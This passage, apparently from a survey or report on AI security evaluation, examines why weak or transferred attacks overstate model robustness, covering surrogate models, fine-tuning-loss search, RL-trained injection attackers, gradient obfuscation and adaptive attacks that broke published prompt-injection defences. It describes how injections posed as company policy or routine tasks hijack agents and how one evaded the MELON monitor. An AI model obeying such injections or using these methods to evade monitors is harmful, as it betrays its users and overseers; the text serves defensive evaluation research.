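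A developer who tests a model with GCG alone, because white-box attacks sound stricter, may report a lower success rate than an outsider with an ordinary account could achieve. The developer should also run TAP or a stronger attack. Having the weights still helps an attacker, who can then run as many searches as their hardware allows without a vendor noticing.

### Training a stand-in for the target

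An attacker who can only query a model can use the answers to train a local copy, called a surrogate or substitute, and then attack the copy with gradients. Papernot, Jha and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) to classifiers of handwritten digits that MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted. They first had the target label 100 to 150 pictures of digits and trained a local model on the labels. Then they altered each picture in the direction that most changed the local model's answer, got new labels from the target, and trained again.

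After 800 queries, attacks developed on simple local copies fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Another copy, whose training started from digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but its attacks still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time.

In another test, attacks built on the surrogate rarely fooled the target, evidently because the target was robust to the attack method. The researchers had trained it to withstand picture changes of up to a certain size. Attacks of that size fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time and the target 1.31%, while the same method applied directly to the target succeeded 0.91% of the time. When the changes were a third larger, the direct attack succeeded 29.56% of the time and the transferred one only 10.30%, so the transfer test again made the target look more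 robust than it was.

An attacker can mimic a language model without building one from scratch, by distilling the target's answers into an existing open-weight model, as Angell and colleagues did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) had argued that only a handful of companies could build a mimic of GPT-3, and that it would be easy to trace who had done it.

### Feedback from a fine-tuning service

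Some vendors let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads prompts with the desired answers, and the service reports a loss for each training step, which measures how far the model was from giving the desired answer. Labunets and colleagues uploaded candidate injections as prompts and the output an attacker would want as the answers. They kept the training steps so small that the model hardly changed, and used the reported losses to score the candidates. This gave them roughly the information that vendors had withheld by limiting access to output probabilities.

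They tested the method on 40 handwritten injections whose goal was a false or misleading answer, such as a wrong summary, and not a tool call:

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection, unchanged | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers as feedback | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with fine-tuning losses as feedback | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The middle row shows what an attacker gains by trying 45 versions of each injection on the model and keeping the best. Using the losses added about 21 percentage points to that. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates both search rows somewhat, but should do so about equally.

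Google had earlier attacked Gemini 1.5 Flash with internal access and 15 million queries, and measured success rates of 0–9%. Labunets and colleagues used 90 fine-tuning calls per injection, although each call scored 1,000 candidates. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Google was looking for a single piece of text that would make the model leak private information in many situations. Even so, a tester with more access and millions of queries can measure a low success rate if the search is too ambitious or badly suited to the task.

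In April 2025, after the researchers reported the problem, Google set a minimum size for training steps and made the service process at least four examples at a time, so customers could no longer match losses to single inputs. OpenAI had started enforcing a minimum step size around January. Google's changes made the Gemini models harder to attack, even though the models' weights stayed the same.

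### Attackers that learn from success

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do similar things. Chen and colleagues used this method to train a small attacker model with only 260 queries per task pair. Most early attempts fail and receive no reward, so the researchers had another language model compare each new attempt with the best so far and reward the more promising one.

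On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained attacker succeeded in 58.0% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. On GPT-5-nano, the figures were 11.5% and 1.6%. Chen and colleagues also report beating TAP on Qwen3-4B by 42.5% to 36.6%, but TAP was using GPT-5-mini as its attacker. With GPT-5, TAP reached 44.6%.

They then replayed attacks developed on GPT-5-nano on other models, using two sets of tasks:

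| Target | 16 banking tasks with one attacker goal | 8 task pairs from all four workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks very resistant on the banking result alone, but it looks like the easiest target on the mixed set. Eight task pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is too big to be explained by chance alone. Under attack in the mixed set, Gemini completed only 6.7% of the users' own tasks, down from 50% without an attack, so many victims would have noticed that something was wrong.

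### When direct attacks find nothing

This kind of training can fail completely against newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter attacker directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They tested it on *AgentDyn*, a benchmark with 560 hijacking cases, with ten injections per case, and none of the 5,600 injections worked on either model.

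The reason lies in how the attacker learns. The training compares a group of K injections for the same case and reinforces those that did better than the rest. If all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. When each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in K = 8 attempts (an invented figure) is 57% when s is 10%, but only 0.8% when s is 0.1%. An attacker that learns only from its successes can't improve until it has one.

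Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker on easier models first. The choice of these stepping stones made an enormous difference:

| Models the attacker trained on, in order | Tested on | Success per injection | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
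| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

For zero successes in 5,600 tries, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.05% on the attacker's success rate. The bound was correct for that attacker, but another attacker, built from the same starting model with the same training method, succeeded on Luna more than two thirds of the time. The first attacker had direct access to Luna, thousands of tries and an adaptive method, and these were not enough to reveal how vulnerable Luna was.

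The stepping stones work because an attacker trained on one model occasionally succeeds on the next, and those few successes are enough to start learning from. A transfer rate of 1% or 2% may therefore be harmless if the attacker can only replay old injections, but it may be enough to start training on the target if the attacker can also query it. For example, the attacker trained on Terra succeeded with 14.2% of its injections on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and with 61.9% after further training on Muse Spark itself.

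Yin and colleagues also tried the attacker on six models that had played no part in its training:

| Target | Standard fixed attack | Trained attacker, per injection | Trained attacker, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence against injections | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
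| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

This differs from an ordinary transfer test because the attacker writes a new injection for every case instead of replaying an old one. But the attacker gets no feedback from the target, so someone with no contact with these models could do the same. With only the fixed attack, five of the six models would have seemed practically immune and about equally safe.

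The averages overstate the attacker's success a little, since it had trained on the benchmark's GitHub tasks, about a third of the cases. Against GPT-6 Luna, its injections succeeded 48.2% of the time on those tasks but only 2.4% of the time on shopping tasks. The main tests also include no Claude model. Still, the attacker worked on AgentDojo without training there, succeeding in 29.9% of cases against Terra within ten tries. The failure of Qwen3-4B's GCG strings on GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence about what better attacks from a stronger source can do.

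### Should secrecy count as robustness?

There is a good case for giving closed models some credit for being closed, because robustness depends on what the attacker can do, and hiding the weights prevents some attacks. A vendor can also watch for suspicious queries, suspend accounts and fix leaks, as Google did with its fine-tuning service. None of this is possible once people have downloaded a model. A company choosing an email assistant benefits from this protection whether it comes from the model itself or from the vendor's controls.

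Security engineers are traditionally wary of relying on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 essay on military ciphers, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Modern encryption follows it by publishing the algorithm and hiding only a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and allow a secret on two conditions: the defender can easily replace it if it leaks, and an attacker cannot extract information about it through queries. Weights meet neither condition well, because replacing them means training another model, and outsiders can use surrogates and fine-tuning losses to learn useful things about them without seeing them.

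*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, accepts that weights may stay secret, but argues that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries. A pure transfer test does not meet that minimum.

Difference alone can protect a model, as long as attackers cannot access it. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that puts the same image classifier in cheap home cameras and in cameras for bank vaults. A burglar could buy a home camera, find an attack on it and use the attack at the bank. To prevent this, they built a different secret key into each copy of the classifier. In a test on handwritten digits, their strongest attack cut accuracy to 0% on the copy it was made for, while a copy with another key was still 98% accurate.

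That second copy was no more robust than the first, and an attacker who got hold of it could presumably break it just as thoroughly. The keys may not have provided most of the protection. With a different attack, accuracy fell to 15% on one ordinary network without a key but stayed at 92% on another that differed only in its random starting point. The protection was much weaker on colour images, and in one case accuracy on the second copy fell from about 90% to 42%.

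Anyone can pay to query a closed language model. If gradients add little to a search for text injections, hiding the weights mostly forces attackers to pay for queries and risk being noticed. It makes sense to treat this protection as a property of the service, which can change quickly, and to judge the model by what attackers can find with queries. Hiding the weights probably matters more for models that read images, since the attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues found with gradients rarely transferred.

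## Gradient obfuscation: defences that only made attacks hard to find

Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into the same problem years before anyone hijacked an AI agent. From about 2016 to 2020, they published many defences that seemed to stop attacks, but other researchers broke most of the ones they tested. Often the defence had left the classifier's weaknesses in place and only made them harder to find by the usual method. Attacks rarely succeeded in those cases because the search for weaknesses had failed, which may also be why an injection transferred from Qwen3-4B fails on GPT-5.

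### How a gradient attack works, and how it fails

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which requires the classifier's weights. The attacker starts from a picture that the classifier labels correctly and decides how far each pixel may change, for example by 8 out of 256 levels of brightness. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current picture.
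2. Move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit.

As a formula, one round is

new picture = clip(old picture + a × sign(gradient))

where a is the size of the step and "clip" enforces the limit. A few hundred rounds are usually enough to take an ordinary classifier of small photographs from 95% accuracy to about 0%. The fast gradient sign method is a cheaper version that takes one large step.

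PGD works only if the gradient is informative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1) before the picture reaches the classifier. If a pixel's brightness goes from 0.30 to 0.31, the rounded picture stays the same, so the loss does not change, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change from 0.49 to 0.51 turns the pixel from black to white, which affects the classifier far more than the same change would without rounding. The defence may therefore make the classifier easier to fool even though PGD fails.

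Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the gradient from any classifier, for instance by making the classifier output only its top label and no probabilities. Every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. Papernot and colleagues called this effect gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes the effect unavoidable.

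### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences would withstand attackers who have the weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

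Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding. The counter-attack runs the defence normally to get the classifier's answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation of the awkward step when it computes the gradient. JPEG compression, for example, returns a picture very close to the one it received, so the attacker can compute the gradient as though the compression did nothing. If g is the compression and f the classifier, then

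gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the attack still finds a picture that fools the classifier. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the picture or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Averaging ten runs was enough to defeat a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network. Averaging also broke a defence that resized and padded pictures at random, although its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

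Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the picture through a very long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generator, a network that turns short codes into pictures of digits. It uses many steps of optimisation to find the closest picture the generator can make to each input, and replaces the input with that picture. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's codes instead of over pixels, so every candidate was a picture that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave unchanged. Their attacks had to change the picture only 1.46 times as much as attacks on an undefended classifier.

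The real Defense-GAN was imperfect, and its errors moved the pictures enough to spoil this attack. BPDA still fooled it 45% of the time. The results for six of the nine defences were:

| Defence | Gradient | Accuracy under attack, according to its developers | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on attacks | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
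| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Usable | 47% | 47% |

The defences use different sets of pictures, so not all the rows are directly comparable, but the first and last rows use the same pictures and the same limit on changes. Adversarial training did worse with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros, than it did alone, although the encoding had seemed to raise its accuracy from 47% to 80%. The encoding had weakened the attacks that the network trained on, so the network learned less from them.

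### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients:

- One large gradient step fools the classifier more often than many small ones.
- Attackers without the weights do better than attackers with them.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit on the changes.
- Random changes fool the classifier where gradient attacks do not.
- A looser limit on the changes does not raise the success rate.

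None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, and an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. So each sign is evidence that the search has gone wrong, but the absence of all five does not show that the search is working. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case.

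Other researchers nevertheless began to use the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals in amounts learned during training. This defence shows none of the five signs. In one test on photographs from 100 categories, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

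Popovic and colleagues tested 16 versions across two types of network and two limits on pixel changes. In all 16, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD and lowered it under PGD with averaging. They recommend adding averaging to the checklist, but say the checklist may still miss some cases.

### When transferred attacks beat direct ones

The second sign on the list concerns transfer. In this research, a successful transferred attack often revealed that a defence did not work.

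Papernot and colleagues showed this with defensive distillation, which trains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities instead of plain labels. The distilled network has very small gradients near its training pictures, so a direct attack with the fast gradient sign method mostly failed. The researchers then trained a substitute network on the distilled network's answers and attacked the substitute. It had normal gradients, and the pictures that fooled it also fooled the distilled network.

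They found the same pattern in a digit classifier trained on attacks with small pixel changes. With changes twice as large as those in training, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the transferred one 38.54%. The transferred attack succeeded almost four times as often even though the attacker knew less about the classifier, so the direct attack must have been a poor one.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes from such cases that a transferred attack can evade any defence that disrupts the search for attacks without correcting the model's mistakes. This is slightly too strong, because the attacker also needs a source model that makes similar mistakes. Without one, the transferred attack will fail too, and the test will not reveal that the model's mistakes remain.

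The thermometer-encoding results showed the same warning sign before anyone broke the defence. The network kept 80% accuracy under its developers' direct attack but only 67% under attacks transferred from another network.

### A network that learned to weaken the attack

A network can learn gradient obfuscation without anyone designing it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. An earlier team had trained a version of it on one-step attacks. A network can do well in such training either by learning to label all nearby pictures correctly or by developing a loss surface so bumpy around each training picture that a single gradient step leads to a harmless picture.

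This network's defence had mostly made attacks harder to find. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The network's gradients were longer than those of the version not trained against attacks (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in directions that did not help the attacker. Gradient length, which the transfer formula of Demontis and colleagues uses to measure vulnerability, is therefore unreliable for a network like this.

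The earlier team had made an argument close to the one about closed models. Many-step attacks did break their network directly, but such attacks seldom transferred. The attacks that did transfer well were one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist. They concluded that it should be safe from attackers without the weights. This was wrong, because one-step attacks computed on other networks were more effective than those computed on the network itself:

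| Version of Inception v3 | Wrong answers, no attack | Direct one-step attack | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Trained on its own one-step attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Trained on its own attacks and those of three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The last row shows the remedy that gives the paper its title. Some of the training attacks come from other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot make them weaker. It learns to resist them instead, and this resistance carried over to attacks from networks not used in training.

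But it did not become much harder to attack directly. Two-step attacks and attacks with a random first step caused errors roughly 60% of the time, about as often as on the version in the second row. Tramèr and colleagues had in effect trained a network to resist transferred attacks without making it robust to an attacker who has the weights. A language model whose developer trains it on published injections could have a similar weakness.

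The obfuscation also makes such a network a poor source of attacks. One-step attacks computed on the second version made a different network, Inception v4, give wrong answers 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the undefended version. So attacks can fail to transfer because the source model's gradients are bad, even if the target is weak and similar to the source.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

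A 2017 competition tested defences only against attackers who did not know which defence they faced. The winner was the image-cleaning filter whose accuracy Uesato and colleagues later reduced to 0% by attacking it directly. Its average accuracy in the competition was 95.3%, which concealed that some of the submitted attacks had already broken it. Tramèr and colleagues mention that its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against these attacks, while another team's defence never fell below 53.6%.

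The cases sort into four groups, depending on whether direct gradient attacks and transferred attacks worked:

| | Transferred attack works | Transferred attack mostly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gradient attack works | Ordinary undefended networks | The image-cleaning filter |
| Direct gradient attack mostly fails | Defensive distillation, thermometer encoding | PixelDefend, adversarial training |

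PixelDefend and adversarial training fall in the same cell, although only PixelDefend is weak. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under transferred attacks, and its vanishing gradients made a direct gradient attack impractical. A gradient-free search then cut its accuracy to 10%. The same search did no better than PGD, a gradient-based attack, against adversarial training.

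When someone has only transferred attacks to use on a closed model, a successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't show that it is robust. A model that resists these attacks could be like the image-cleaning filter, PixelDefend or the one defence that held. Uesato and colleagues point out that a classifier that is not robust can have any accuracy under transferred attacks, from zero to its normal level, depending on how similar the source model is to it.

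Equally low success rates for direct and transferred attacks don't prove much either. When Papernot and colleagues trained their digit classifier on larger changes, both rates fell to about 1%, which suggested real robustness, but both attacks used the same one-step method. Tramèr and colleagues later trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks with a random start. Its accuracy was over 90% against those attacks but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

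### Standards for testing a defence

A defence can have weaknesses that random tests would almost never find. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. They therefore want evaluators to use adaptive attacks, which involve studying how the particular defence works and building the attack most likely to defeat it. They consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

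They still recommend transferred attacks as a check on the direct attack. The source model should be as similar to the target as possible, ideally the same model without the defence, or several models attacked together. If the transferred attack does better than the direct one, the evaluator should fix the direct attack. They also advise running the attack on the model with the defence removed, to check that it works at all. An outsider who tests a closed model with injections developed on a small open-weight model can follow little of this advice, because they have no close copy of the closed model and cannot switch off its defences.

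Carlini and colleagues add that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. A year later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) provided plenty of evidence for that by examining 13 defences from leading conferences. By then, nearly all developers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13, and most were no more robust than an undefended network.

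They used well-known methods, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Many developers had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the search the wrong goal. If a high loss does not mean a wrong answer, even a perfect search for the highest loss can fail to fool the classifier.

The second mistake has a close parallel in agent hijacking, where GCG optimises for what the agent says, although the attack's success depends on what the agent does. A model might therefore withstand a long, compute-intensive GCG search only because the search optimised the wrong objective.

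Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That was reasonable at the time, but language models used as attackers have since automated part of the work, at least for text, by changing their approach based on the target's answers.

### The defence that held

Among the nine defences from ICLR 2018, adversarial training kept the accuracy that its developers had reported. It trains a network on attacks that PGD computes afresh against the current version of the network throughout training. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

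average over training pictures of (highest loss over all allowed changes)

PGD can only approximate the highest loss, but its many small steps come much closer to it than the single large step that Inception v3 had learned to weaken. When a weakness appears during training, the attacks soon exploit it, and the network learns to correct it.

The evidence that this robustness is real comes from several attempts to disprove it. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the reported accuracy, and the developers had checked for all five warning signs. Uesato and colleagues used a search that makes random changes to all pixels at once and compares the results, so misleading gradients do not affect it. The search found successful attacks that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of pictures. PGD also reached similar loss values from different random starting points, which suggests that it was not getting stuck.

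Even so, at 47% accuracy, an attacker can fool the network on more than half of the pictures. Training on one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The paper finds no defence satisfactory overall for current systems that process both images and text.

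### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. The new rates, as a share of test cases, were:

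| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
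| Relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. Static attacks had rarely worked on either defence, and had succeeded 2% of the time on Meta SecAlign. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks.

The attacks all follow the same loop: propose some candidates, score them, keep the best and use the results to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

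- Gradient search with GCG, used only on RPO, where it reached 96%.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model had 32 sessions of five tries per test case and learned from its scores.
- Evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another criticised the results.
- A contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 combinations of models, tasks and defences.

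The successful injections often presented the harmful action as part of the user's own task. One injection that got past Prompt Sandwiching said that company policy required the agent to invite a certain person to the workspace before it could continue. Repeating the user's request does not help here, because the agent treats the invitation as part of that request. Another injection got past a filter by describing deleting a file as routine record-keeping, and nothing in the text looked like an attack.

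Attackers can exploit the details of a defence, as they did with MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Attackers who knew this added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions in it. The agent then made the harmful call only in the first run, so the call did not trigger the alarm.

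Human participants broke every combination in the contest. On a selected subset, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants together in 100%. This doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search, since hundreds of people were trying and a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But a developer who had relied on the search alone would have wrongly counted nearly a third of those cases as safe.

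Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best possible result of an evaluation is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken". By this standard, a low attack success rate is better evidence of robustness the harder someone tried to raise it.

There are reasons not to read the table as a measure of everyday risk. The researchers gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider often would not see. And a search beats a static attack partly because it gets many tries per case, so better wording does not explain all of the jump from 2% to 96%.

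Results from 2026 are mixed. *AutoDojo*'s generated injections rarely hijacked DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind PIGuard, whereas Nasr and colleagues succeeded 71% of the time against that filter with a different setup. But Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded about half the time against a Qwen model with the SecOPD defence.

### How far the comparison goes

Researchers have mistaken the failure of weak attacks for robustness in both image classifiers and closed language models. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any test, whether the planned attack would find the model's weaknesses if it had them. GCG strings from Qwen3-4B would probably not find weaknesses in GPT-5, but the 12,000 attempts that people made on Claude Opus 4.5 probably would find that model's weaknesses, and they did find a few.

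Unlike a defence that obfuscates gradients, a closed model may have useful gradients that outsiders cannot compute simply because the company keeps the weights private. A transferred attack can fail even if the developer made no mistake and built no bad defence. The company can compute the gradients and run direct attacks itself, so it has less excuse than an academic for offering only transfer results as evidence of robustness.

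The warning signs don't carry over well from images to text either. With images, PGD is such a good search that something must be wrong if random changes or transferred attacks beat it. No equally reliable search exists for text. Hofer and colleagues found that random token swaps worked at least as well as gradient-guided ones on Qwen3-4B, probably because gradients are a noisy guide to text, not because the model's gradients were obfuscated. An evaluator who applied the image checklist would have wrongly suspected obfuscation.

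One of the five signs does have a fair equivalent for agents. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the test is broken. The matching check is whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when the user asks for it.

The three large re-evaluations broke or seriously weakened 32 of the 34 defences they covered, which is a good reason to doubt a new defence that has faced only static attacks. But the same odds do not apply to every closed model. Most of the 34 were research prototypes, often added to a model that was weak without them, whereas a commercial developer can keep training its model on new attacks as people find them. Such training is closer to adversarial training than to JPEG compression, provided that the new attacks target the current model. If the developer trains on a fixed collection of attacks instead, it is closer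 to Meta SecAlign.

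## How attacker effort changes the measured success rate

A low attack success rate means little unless someone tried hard to raise it, so readers need to know how much effort went into a test. Effort has several parts, which researchers rarely report together.

### What an attacker spends

While developing an attack, an attacker queries the target to see how it responds to each draft. A search also uses computation, and a stronger attacking model achieves more with the same number of queries, as TAP's results on GPT-5 showed. Human experts contribute time and ideas, and money can buy more of any of these. Once the attack is ready, the attacker may get one try at the victim's agent or thousands.

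The different kinds of attacker effort are hard to add up. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, a GCG search tested about 2,000 times as many candidates as a TAP search but took only two and a half times as long. Computation is a fairer unit for comparing automated attacks, since it reflects both the small amount of processing in a token swap on a small model and the larger amount in a rewrite by a large one. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model processes. But outsiders don't know how many parameters most closed models have, and computation leaves out human work.

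Human work can be the largest part of an attacker's effort. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that required over 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists and $120,000 in model usage fees. It contains 3,876 attack tasks, an average of about four hours and $31 each. These averages overstate the effort per attack, because the same work also built more than 50 simulated services, such as copies of Gmail and PayPal.

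The researchers optimised these attacks on one stand-in agent and then ran them on others. Even the most resistant agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had an attack success rate of over 25%. But the researchers put no effort into developing the attacks against any agent other than the stand-in. The same is true of every transferred attack, however much work its developers did on the source model. A test that moves even a small part of that effort to the target may produce a very different result.

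### From 11% to 81%

An early US government test, published in January 2025 by CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), showed how large the difference can be. The target was an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo's existing attacks hijacked the upgraded model much less often than its predecessor, and the strongest succeeded in 11% of cases.

Staff from the American institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on the rest. The strongest attack succeeded in 81% of cases on these unseen tasks, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

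The new model was better at resisting the old attacks, but someone who had tested only those would have greatly overestimated its robustness. It is less clear how much of the increase in success rate came from fitting the attacks to the model, because a skilled team with fresh ideas might have written injections that work better on every model. Running the new attacks on other models would help to separate the two effects. Attacks that were stronger in general would do just as well there, while attacks that exploited something peculiar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would work mainly on it.

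CAISI also doesn't report how many hours or queries the new attacks took. The result therefore shows that the 11% figure far underestimated what a capable attacker could do, but not how much effort it takes to do better.

### What repeated tries reveal

Attackers can also raise their success rate by trying the same attack again. When the chance of success per try, p, varies between cases, the formula for repeated tries has to be applied to each case before averaging:

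average success in k tries = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k] over all cases

The more p varies between cases, the less repeated attempts raise the success rate. In CAISI's test with five attacker goals, 25 tries raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. An attack that worked 71% of the time in four fifths of the cases and never in the rest would give the same results, though the real variation is probably more gradual. The mildest goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Running a malicious program was among the easy goals, and stealing a large amount of data was among the hard ones.

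Later results fit the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for strong attacks in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the hijacking competition. The table compares them with two simple models:

| Tries | Measured on Opus 4.5 | If every case had a 4.7% chance per try | If 63% of cases had a 7.5% chance and the rest had none |
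|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63% |

The last column fits well for such a crude model, but that does not prove that Opus 4.5 is immune in 37% of cases, because other mixtures could fit just as well. If the attack had a 0.1% chance per try in those cases, for example, 100 tries would add only about 3.5 percentage points to the total. But if the tries were independent, the figures do rule out the same chance of success in every case.

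### Refining an attack or repeating it

An attacker with a limited number of queries has to choose between improving an injection and simply using it more often. Here are three invented ways to spend 100 queries, each of which goes either to refining the attack or to a real try:

| Queries spent on refining | Tries left | Chance of success per try | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
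| 90, with a small improvement | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 90, with a large improvement | 10 | 20% | 89% |

In the second row, refining made the attack five times as effective, but repeating the original would have worked better. A study that reports only the single-try success rate would miss this. It would also exaggerate the benefit of searching for a better attack over repeating the same one if the search got many more queries.

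The formula allows a rough comparison of the old and new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the old attack had an 11% chance of success in every case, 15 tries with it would have done as well as one try with the new attack, which succeeded 81% of the time. Since success rates usually vary between cases, the old attack would probably have needed many more tries, and might never have reached 81%.

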